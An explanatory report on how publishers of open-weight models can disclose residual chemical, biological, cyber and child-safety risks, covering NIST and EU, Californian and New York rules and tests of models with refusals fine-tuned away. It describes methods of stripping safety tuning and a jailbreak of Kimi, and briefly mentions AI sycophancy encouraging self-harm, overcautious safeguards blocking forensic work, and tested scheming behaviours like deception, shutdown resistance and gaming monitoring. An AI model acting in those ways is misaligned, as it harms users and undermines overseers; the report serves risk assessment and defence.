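# Disclosing the remaining risks of open-weight AI models: chemical, biological, cyber and child-safety harms

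## What residual risk means for a model anyone can download

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on. Well-known examples are DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. With a hosted model such as Anthropic's Claude, users send requests to the company's computers and never receive the weights.

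Most publishers of open-weight models (the organisations that train a model and release its weights) keep back the training code and data, although the models are often called "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. On some tasks there may be no gap. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 rebuilds software projects from scratch better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot also says Kimi K3 trails the top closed models overall.

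A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a huge body of text. Publishers then usually add safety tuning, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. This mostly changes what the model will answer and leaves its knowledge in place. A deployer, anyone who runs the downloaded model in a product or service, can add a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or answers so that harmful ones can be blocked. The publisher describes the model's uses, tests and limits in a model card, which is the natural place to disclose risk.

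### The definition, and what NIST asks for

The term "residual risk" comes from general risk management. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023, applies it to AI. The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Its first chapter, *Framing Risk*, defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", a definition taken from the international standard ISO Guide 73.

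The most important clause for disclosure is Manage 1.4 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). It defines negative residual risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks" and calls for documentation of those risks "to both downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". The acquirers and end users are the people who bear the risk, but the clause doesn't require anyone to show them the documentation. NIST's *Manage*, part of the companion Playbook, suggests procedures for disclosing residual risks to "relevant downstream AI actors", together with known limitations, requirements for safe operation and warning labels.

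The wording of Manage 1.4 doesn't quite fit open-weight models, because it addresses risks to acquirers and end users. Someone hurt by a chemical weapon, or a child in an abuse image, is usually neither, so a publisher who followed it literally could leave out the worst harms. NIST's chapter on framing risk is broader and includes "affected individuals and communities". The word "unmitigated" is also awkward, because it could suggest that a partly treated risk need not be listed. NIST can't have intended this, since it tells organisations to record risks that received only minimal mitigation.

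In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much residual risk to tolerate and asks it to show that its system stays within that limit. NIST also asks for a record of the risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured", so a model card should state which harms were not tested. NIST is now revising the framework, but the changes it names concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, not residual risk.

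Residual risk needs a more specific definition for an open-weight model: the risk that remains with stated safeguards in place, under stated conditions of use. A downloaded model may not keep the safeguards it was released with, as a hosted model normally does, so a figure for the remaining risk means little unless readers know which safeguards the publisher assumed.

### How open weights differ from a hosted model

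Open-weight models are hard to manage because people can modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats these three reasons.

The freedom to modify a model is partly a matter of degree. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on their own examples, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way too. But the company can monitor the service and shut it down, which nobody can do once the weights are public. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filter outside it, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards inside any model. In their view, tamper resistance can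 only make this more laborious.

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could detect this because the requests ran through its own systems, and it banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, as CBS News reported. The publisher of an open-weight model would probably never have learned of such use. Because the publisher has no full record of how people use its model, it must base the claims in its disclosure mainly on tests.

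Casper and colleagues illustrate irreversible spread by contrasting two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting platforms can remove a model, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find or keep a copy. Fixes also spread poorly because no deployer has to install them. A publisher can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back, so the most important testing has to happen before release.

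### Four conditions for one model

One set of weights has several residual risks, depending on who controls the safeguards and whether any remain. Four conditions cover most of what a reader needs to know.

| Condition | What limits harmful answers | Who controls those limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As released | The publisher's safety tuning and any filtering of the training data | The publisher, until release |
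| Behind a deployer's guard model | The same, plus the guard model | The deployer |
| After harmless fine-tuning | Whatever safety tuning survives the new training | The deployer, who may not know that it has weakened |
| After deliberate removal of safety tuning | Only the limits of what the model knows and can do | Whoever holds the file |

The conditions can occur together. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on medical notes and then puts a guard model in front of it, testing the guard model with the original weights would not show how safe the hospital's system is.

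A model carries risk even as released. CBS News reported that Mindgard, an AI security company, got past the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and obtained dangerous material on weapons and cyberattacks. Once the safety tuning is removed, refusal rates are no longer informative, and the risk depends on what the model is capable of. Publishers can measure this by worst-case fine-tuning, which means training a copy of the model to be as capable as possible in a harm domain.

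Removing a model's refusals is common enough to plan for. In May 2026, NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by WXXI News, that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models altered to stop refusing, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures don't show how many people use the models or for what. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against taking this as evidence of safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

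Reporting only the last condition, which is usually the worst, is nearly enough for deciding whether to release the weights. But most users have neither the skill nor a reason to strip a model's safeguards, and a company choosing a model for customer service needs to know how the ordinary version behaves and what its own changes could do to it. Reporting only on the model as released is a worse choice, because the publisher cannot keep downloaded copies in that state.

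### Losing safety tuning by accident

A deployer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data from up to five fields (mathematics, programming, general instructions, medicine and law), producing 16 altered models. They compared each one's average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests with the rate before fine-tuning.

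Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused fewer harmful requests than before. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Programming data reduced one Llama model's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but barely changed the rate for a Qwen model of similar size, so a deployer can't predict the loss from the subject of the training data. Testing on one benchmark isn't enough either, because a medical version of another Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another.

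In a separate case, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on a standard benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions hardly changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%. A deployer who checked only the medical answers would have had little reason to suspect that refusals had fallen.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. One explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the weights, which training on almost any broad task overwrites. Other researchers dispute that safety is so separate from capability. Fine-tuning also doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning lowered safety in the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models but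 improved it in UltraMedical.

The *SafeTune* figures come from single runs of one training recipe on fairly small models, so they are better evidence that the problem is common than of how large it will be for a given product. They also measure refusals rather than danger. Fine-tuning a model to write code can weaken its refusals without adding any information about pathogens, so the harm it could enable depends on what information the model already contained. A publisher therefore needs the capability tests of the fourth condition to interpret the third. Publishers can't test every future fine-tune, but they can test a few typical ones, report the spread of results, and tell deployers to repeat the safety tests on the final model.

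### What open weights are good for

The benefits of open-weight models also come from the freedom to alter them and run them privately, most clearly in defence. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company's investigators needed to reverse-engineer the break-in. The safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models, CBS News reports. Even models without refusals have legitimate uses. A researcher at a US counterterrorism centre told NPR that police may use one to simulate possible attacks.

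Open weights help researchers because some methods for studying how a model works require access to them. The release of DeepSeek R1 let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Open weights also help protect privacy, since a clinic or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to an outside company. Tse and colleagues list other benefits, including use without a reliable internet connection, adaptation to languages that large companies neglect, lower costs for new developers and less concentration of power in a few firms.

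People disagree about how far these benefits outweigh the risks. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights and argued that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits may outweigh the added risk where a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues cite this passage without that condition, but a publisher of a highly capable model has to examine whether the condition holds. This includes estimating marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

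### Who reads a disclosure

Deployers have the most immediate use for a disclosure of residual risk, because they decide whether to build on the model, which guard model to add, and what to retest after fine-tuning. NIST points out that a deployer may not recognise that its use carries different risks from those the original developer saw. Results from tests with a guard model and after fine-tuning help deployers most, provided the publisher names the guard model and the kind of fine-tuning it tried.

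Hosting platforms choose which models to carry and which altered versions to take down. Taking down a stripped model achieves more when the model has a dangerous ability that people can't easily get elsewhere. To judge this, a platform needs the results for the fourth condition and a comparison with existing models.

Releasing a model's weights can't be undone. A regulator has to judge whether the publisher properly assessed the risk beforehand, and which releases deserve that scrutiny. *Beyond the Binary* argues that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ too much in capability and risk for one rule to suit them all.

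Defenders include the people who secure computer networks, screen orders for synthetic DNA or search for child sexual abuse material. They have no control over the model and must assume that some users will remove its safety tuning. To decide which protections to strengthen first, they need an account of the harmful tasks the model makes easier without that tuning. The account should not include instructions for those tasks.

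Outside researchers need the publisher's methods as well as its scores to decide whether to believe the publisher and what to test next. Casper and colleagues found that model cards often omit details such as how much training data the publisher filtered out, and that this makes it hard to explain why filtering seemed to work for one model and fail for another.

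## Choosing the harm domains and meeting the legal duties

For the largest models, the law determines some of the harm domains to cover. The EU, California and New York all require some developers to assess or plan for catastrophic harms, mainly from weapons and cyberattacks. A publisher that worked only from those rules could easily leave out child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and many open-weight models are too small to fall under the strictest rules. So a publisher has to meet its legal duties and then decide for itself which domains its disclosure should cover.

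### The EU AI Act and its open-source exemption

The EU AI Act places duties on anyone who offers a "general-purpose AI model" in the EU. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, a typical amount for a model with a billion parameters. Offering a model for download in the EU counts, so the Act also applies to publishers in the United States and China.

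Every such provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, also requires two sets of documents. One describes the model's training, testing and evaluation results for regulators who ask. The other explains the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. Providers of open-source models do not have to produce either set if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The Commission's FAQ adds that the provider must not make money from the licence, so an open-weight model may not qualify for the exemption.

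The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Article 51, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, but can argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests. Recital 104 of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk. Its provider must run adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

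The publisher of an exempt model trained with half the threshold amount of computation has no duty under Article 53 to document its safety tests for anyone. Most people who alter models have no such duty either. Under the Commission's interpretation, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the new training uses more than a third of the original computation, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

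### What the Code of Practice asks for

Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The chapter on systemic risk, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four risks that signatories must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
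- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

A signatory normally has to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The signatory can redact the report only where national security law requires. For open-weight models, the most useful part compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk once testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities, which can involve fine-tuning. Testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers they have in mind. The report also contains all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

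The provider must also explain why the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. For an open-weight model, one such condition is that somebody removes the safety tuning. This is close to certain, so a justification that depends on the model refusing harmful requests would fail almost as soon as the weights were public.

The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove details that are commercially sensitive or would weaken safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. A publisher can therefore follow the Code and still leave deployers and hosting platforms without the figures they need. Publishing the comparison from the Model Report, without hazardous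 detail, would fix much of this.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted procedural rules for its model evaluations in July. Companies that build on a model can report suspected breaches by its provider through a dedicated channel. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

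*Article 93* also allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall can't reach copies that people already have, so the Commission could achieve more by acting before the weights are public, for instance by accepting a binding commitment to add safeguards.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and does not exempt open-weight models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report, but it can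 be limited to basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The cyber clause fits open-weight models badly, because a criminal who directs the model at each step is providing the oversight. A publisher that relied on SB 53 alone to define its cyber domain could leave out these human-directed attacks, which network defenders most need to know about.

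New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days in most cases.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What must be public | What goes to regulators or deployers |
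| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, exempt open-source model | Publishers of general-purpose models without systemic risk | Summary of training content | No routine safety documentation |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Publishers of models as capable as the most advanced, presumed above 10^25 operations | Summary of training content and, under the Code, sometimes a summary of the Model Report | Full Model Report and incident reports to the AI Office; capabilities and limitations to companies building on the model |
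| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report; large developers also publish a risk framework | Incident reports; large developers also summarise risks from their internal use of models |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety framework | Incident reports |

### Voluntary frameworks and the three zones

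Voluntary guidance covers more publishers. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), NIST asks developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk before release and be open about how they managed it. The first draft, published in 2024, gave biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, CSAM and non-consensual intimate images as examples of harms to prevent. The second draft, from January 2025, added detailed appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on child safety.

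Other frameworks focus on who should act. According to Tse and colleagues, under the AI safety framework of TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, model providers and open-source communities should agree on shared rules, tell users about a downloaded model's risks and the users' own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues refer to version 2.0 of the framework in their text but cite version 3.0, from September 2026, so a publisher should check the wording in the newer version. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, published guidance in 2024 that divides the work among model providers, those who adapt models, hosting services and application developers. A list of prohibited uses helps deployers who want to comply, but it isn't evidence of what someone who ignores it could still do with the model.

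The most specific framework for open weights is the one by Tse and colleagues, which the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI published in 2026. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the released model and for likely modifications, including versions without refusals. The publisher can release the weights with documentation and some monitoring.
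- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the publisher and hosting platforms. The publisher restricts access or widens it in stages, for example by starting with vetted researchers or a hosted service.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a red line in some domain, and the publisher suspends or postpones the release.

A model qualifies for the green zone only if its stripped version is also acceptable. Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is an example of the yellow zone. Z.AI cited dual-use risks and first gave the model only to vetted security partners. It then widened access and offered the model through a hosted service, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged releases like this give defenders time to prepare.

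A publisher places a model in a zone by considering how people will deploy it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could absorb the harm. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should cross a risk threshold at a lower capability level than a hosted one, because its publisher can't filter or monitor users. This seems right, but they leave the final placement to a "holistic judgment". Two careful publishers could therefore put the same model in different zones, so the zone's colour is of little use to readers without the evidence behind it.

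Publishers have not consistently supplied that evidence. *Beyond the Binary* noted in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, contrast OpenAI, which delayed gpt-oss for further safety tests, with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. The two Chinese companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders could not check that judgment.

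### How child safety drops out

Rules on catastrophic risk bring weapons and cyber harms into a disclosure, while criminal law and publishers' content policies bring in child safety. The EU has just added a ban on AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual sexual content, which applies from 2 December 2026 according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These child-safety rules forbid an outcome but don't generally require a publisher to measure and report how easily someone could produce it with an altered copy of the model.

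The catastrophic-risk rules do little to fill this gap. SB 53 covers only single incidents with many casualties or enormous damage, which excludes child sexual abuse because it harms one child at a time. The EU Code mentions CSAM only as an example for signatories to consider when they first list possible risks. A risk counts as systemic under the Code only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small image models can also produce abuse images. A signatory could therefore consider CSAM, correctly conclude that the risk isn't systemic, and not mention it again.

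Two documents written to these rules show the resulting gaps in coverage of child safety. The framework by Tse and colleagues takes its red lines from a companion document that covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, but not child safety. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss covers sexual content involving minors only in the ordinary refusal tests on the released model. OpenAI used worst-case fine-tuning only for biology and cybersecurity, so the card reports how often the original model refuses requests for such content but gives no information about a copy that no longer refuses.

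### Four tests for including a domain

A publisher can avoid these accidents of legal history by asking the same four questions about every domain: how severe the harm would be, how often it is likely to happen, whether the model's modalities (the kinds of input and output it handles) enable it, and whether the safeguards survive release. The table gives the answers for a capable general-purpose model.

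| Domain | Severity | Frequency | Modalities that matter | Do safeguards survive release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Potentially enormous, because some diseases spread | Very rare | Text; images and scientific tools can add to it | Refusals don't; gaps in knowledge from filtered training data may |
| Chemical weapons | Many deaths, usually in one area | Rare | Text; images and scientific tools can add to it | The same, provided the filtering covered chemistry |
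| Cyberattacks | From small thefts to the failure of hospitals or power supplies | Constant | Code, and tools that let the model act on a computer | Refusals don't; filtering is hard without damaging ordinary programming skill |
| Child sexual abuse | Grave and lasting for each child | Common | Images and video, but also text | Refusals and external filters don't; limits from training data may |

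A domain belongs in the disclosure if the model's modalities enable the harm and the harm is either severe or frequent. Severity and frequency are separate criteria because nobody can estimate the probability of a rare attack well enough to make their product a useful score. Biological weapons qualify on severity, although attacks are very rare. Child sexual abuse qualifies on both severity and frequency, even though it would never meet a threshold based on mass casualties.

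The question about modalities can narrow a domain without removing it. A publisher whose model produces only text can leave out image generation and say why, but it still has to consider whether the model could write sexual text about children or help someone approach or coerce a child. Deployers may connect the model to other software, so the publisher should also consider what the model enables when it can call an image generator or run code.

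Whether a model's safeguards survive attempts to remove them affects how much its publisher needs to test and report. A publisher can't call a safeguard durable just because most people lack the skill to remove it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's, and point out that these groups interact. One capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

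Filtering hazardous material out of the training data holds up better. Tse and colleagues describe it as one of the most durable defences now available, because a user can't reactivate something the model never learned. But a user can supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool, and the model may be able to apply it. The publisher should therefore disclose which domains it filtered and whether it tested the model with outside information.

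A publisher can include a domain without committing to an expensive study. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with cheap methods such as multiple-choice tests. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one, so failure can be enough to rule out elevated risk. Success is weaker evidence that the risk is elevated, because the simplified task may have given the model help that an attacker wouldn't have. More expensive and realistic tests are appropriate when the cheap ones are too easy for the model or give inconclusive or worrying results.

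They illustrate this with three tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. The cheapest test points the model to the relevant section of code, which makes the task easier than a real attack. The second is closer to an expert's working conditions, and the most expensive covers a larger and more varied set of flaws. This approach suits small publishers, but those releasing open weights should run even the cheap tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Otherwise they could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability and stop testing too early.

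### Why chemical and biological results belong apart

Laws and company frameworks often treat chemical and biological weapons as one category, and the EU Code and SB 53 add radiological and nuclear weapons to it. This suits legislators, who want to cover every weapon of mass destruction, but it works badly for reporting test results because chemical and biological weapons require different knowledge, materials and practical skills. A model could be strong in molecular biology and mediocre in chemistry, or the reverse, and a combined score would hide the difference.

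Mougan and colleagues say that a useful evaluation must be specific, meaning closely enough connected to the risk being assessed. Testing a model with questions about viruses provides little evidence about its chemical weapons risk. A publisher that tested only biology and reported a low "chemical and biological" risk would have no evidence for the chemical part of that claim.

The consequences and the defences differ as well. A chemical release mostly harms people near it, while an infectious agent can spread far beyond the place of the attack. DNA synthesis companies can screen orders, but this doesn't stop someone buying a toxic chemical. Chemical weapons have their own international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers assess how new technologies affect the treaty banning these weapons. Those defending against chemical and biological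 attacks each need results they can use, even if the publisher puts both sets of results under one heading to match a legal form.

### Radiological and nuclear harm, manipulation and loss of control

The main reasons to add radiological and nuclear weapons are their severity and the law, since the EU Code and SB 53 name both. One objection is that information is rarely the main obstacle to building them. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material and industrial facilities, which governments guard closely and a language model can't supply. Radiological weapons are easier to build but still require radioactive material. For most publishers, an inexpensive screening test and a short, separate statement of the result should be enough. If the model does unexpectedly well on the test, or comes with tools for specialised engineering, the publisher needs expert evaluation.

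It is harder to decide whether to include harmful manipulation. Tse and colleagues give a reason to think open weights make it worse. A company that hosts a model can add watermarks or other labels to its output, but people who run the model themselves can remove them and then produce large amounts of text, audio or video with no detectable mark of origin. Frequency and modalities are therefore both reasons to include the domain, especially for models that generate realistic voices or video.

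Manipulation is hard to measure. A persuasive answer in a test doesn't show that a campaign would change an election, and ordinary advertising uses many of the same skills. Providers of models with systemic risk who sign the EU Code must still assess it. Other providers could report narrower things they can measure, such as whether the model will impersonate a real person and whether its labels remain after fine-tuning, and say that they haven't estimated the effect on society.

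The sharpest disagreement is over loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes it worse than hosting the same model. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Their position has some logic. If a model would resist shutdown or deceive its operators in either setting, the danger comes from how the developer trained it, so a framework about the effects of openness can reasonably concentrate on misuse.

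Other developers test for loss of control, including some that publish weights. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which releases open-weight models and co-wrote the companion framework, tested models for self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). OpenAI assessed gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, a related capability, alongside biological, chemical and cyber risks. The EU Code and SB 53 both name loss of control, so a publisher subject to either can't justify omitting it by citing the lack of evidence about openness.

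For a disclosure of residual risk, the publishers who test have the better argument. Tse and colleagues ask whether openness adds to the risk, but a deployer also needs to know the model's total risk. Openness plausibly does add to it, because a publisher that discovers deceptive behaviour after release can't withdraw the weights. Tse and colleagues also warn that flaws in a widely used open model, including an ability to game monitoring, can spread to many applications at once. Their red lines include loss of control, and a publisher would have to suspend the release of a model that crossed one. It can't know whether a model has done so without testing.

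The entry on loss of control can be short for a model with little ability to act on its own. For a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks, the publisher should report tests of deception, resistance to shutdown and self-replication, and say how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. As Tse and colleagues suggest, the model card should also state whether extended reasoning is switched on, whether safety monitoring covers the full reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains despite the monitoring.

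## Testing the model with its safety tuning removed

After choosing its harm domains, a publisher has to measure what the model could do in each. Publishers usually send the finished model harmful requests and count the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this approach is flawed because it tests only the version the publisher released. OpenAI ran their study before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, and it is an example of a more informative test.

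The released model's refusal rate gives only a lower bound on misuse. If the model answers 3% of harmful questions about pathogens, anyone who downloads it can get at least those answers. They may get far more from a copy without safety tuning, and the refusal rate doesn't measure how good those answers would be. Two models could both refuse 97% of the questions even though one is weak in biology and the other could correct a specialist's mistakes. A disclosure therefore needs to include capability results for each domain from a copy of the model with refusals removed.

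The difference was large on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and added biology training, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

Tse and colleagues call such tests necessary before releasing open weights, but publishers rarely report them. Casper and colleagues looked through the technical reports of leading open-weight models and knew of only one model, gpt-oss, with reported results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

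### The safety gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, give a name to what refusal rates miss. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. The ideal measurement would use realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but publishing such a set would itself be hazardous. They use a stand-in made of two parts:

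effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that the model answers correctly. These questions are harmless and serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful questions that the model answers instead of refusing.

Model size matters more once safety tuning is removed. Across the Llama-3 family, accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If both complied with 5% of harmful requests, they would score 0.03 and 0.04 and look about equally safe. They would score 0.52 and 0.81 if losing their safety tuning raised compliance to 95%.

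Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and in the Qwen-2.5 family. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while the altered models complied with as many as 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, because safety tuning leaves a model's knowledge in place. With safeguards intact, the combined score stayed roughly flat as model size increased, so someone who tested only those versions would have missed the growing risk.

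The score is too crude to measure danger in absolute terms. A model that knows nothing could score about 0.25 by guessing on four-option questions. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used in their place, in which case the score overstates the risk. The comparison between sizes is more useful. A publisher that releases a model in several sizes can't rely on tests of the smallest, and Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate the gap before training, while they can still change the planned size.

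### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals shows what it can already do, but an attacker may also train it to do more. Wallace and colleagues tested for both to see whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to the level OpenAI's safety policy calls "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

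OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a large computing budget (for example, millions of dollars). This attacker could retrain gpt-oss substantially but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

OpenAI first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a general science benchmark.

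OpenAI then trained one version of the model to be more capable in biology and another to be more capable in cybersecurity. The biology version learned to search the web as it reasoned. Its training data included specialist questions, as well as laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. The cyber version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a program or system to find a hidden string. It could use a web browser and a terminal with standard security tools, but OpenAI blocked websites that contained the solutions.

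The table combines results from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The main comparison is with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Result after worst-case fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form biological risk questions | Knowledge of the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, and level with other open models within the margin of error |
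| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that people rarely write down | 63% or 80%, depending on the baseline | Between the two baselines and about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing realistic errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the other open models |
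| Professional capture-the-flag | Finding and exploiting software flaws | None | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Cyber range | Attacking a simulated network from start to finish | None | 0% without help, the same as o3 |

On tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3, while the model card puts o3 first. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the release version, so their numbers aren't exactly comparable. A one-point difference is also too small to establish which model is better.

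SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with OpenAI on four further biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In a wider assessment that included people trying to draw out dangerous answers, SecureBio still rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

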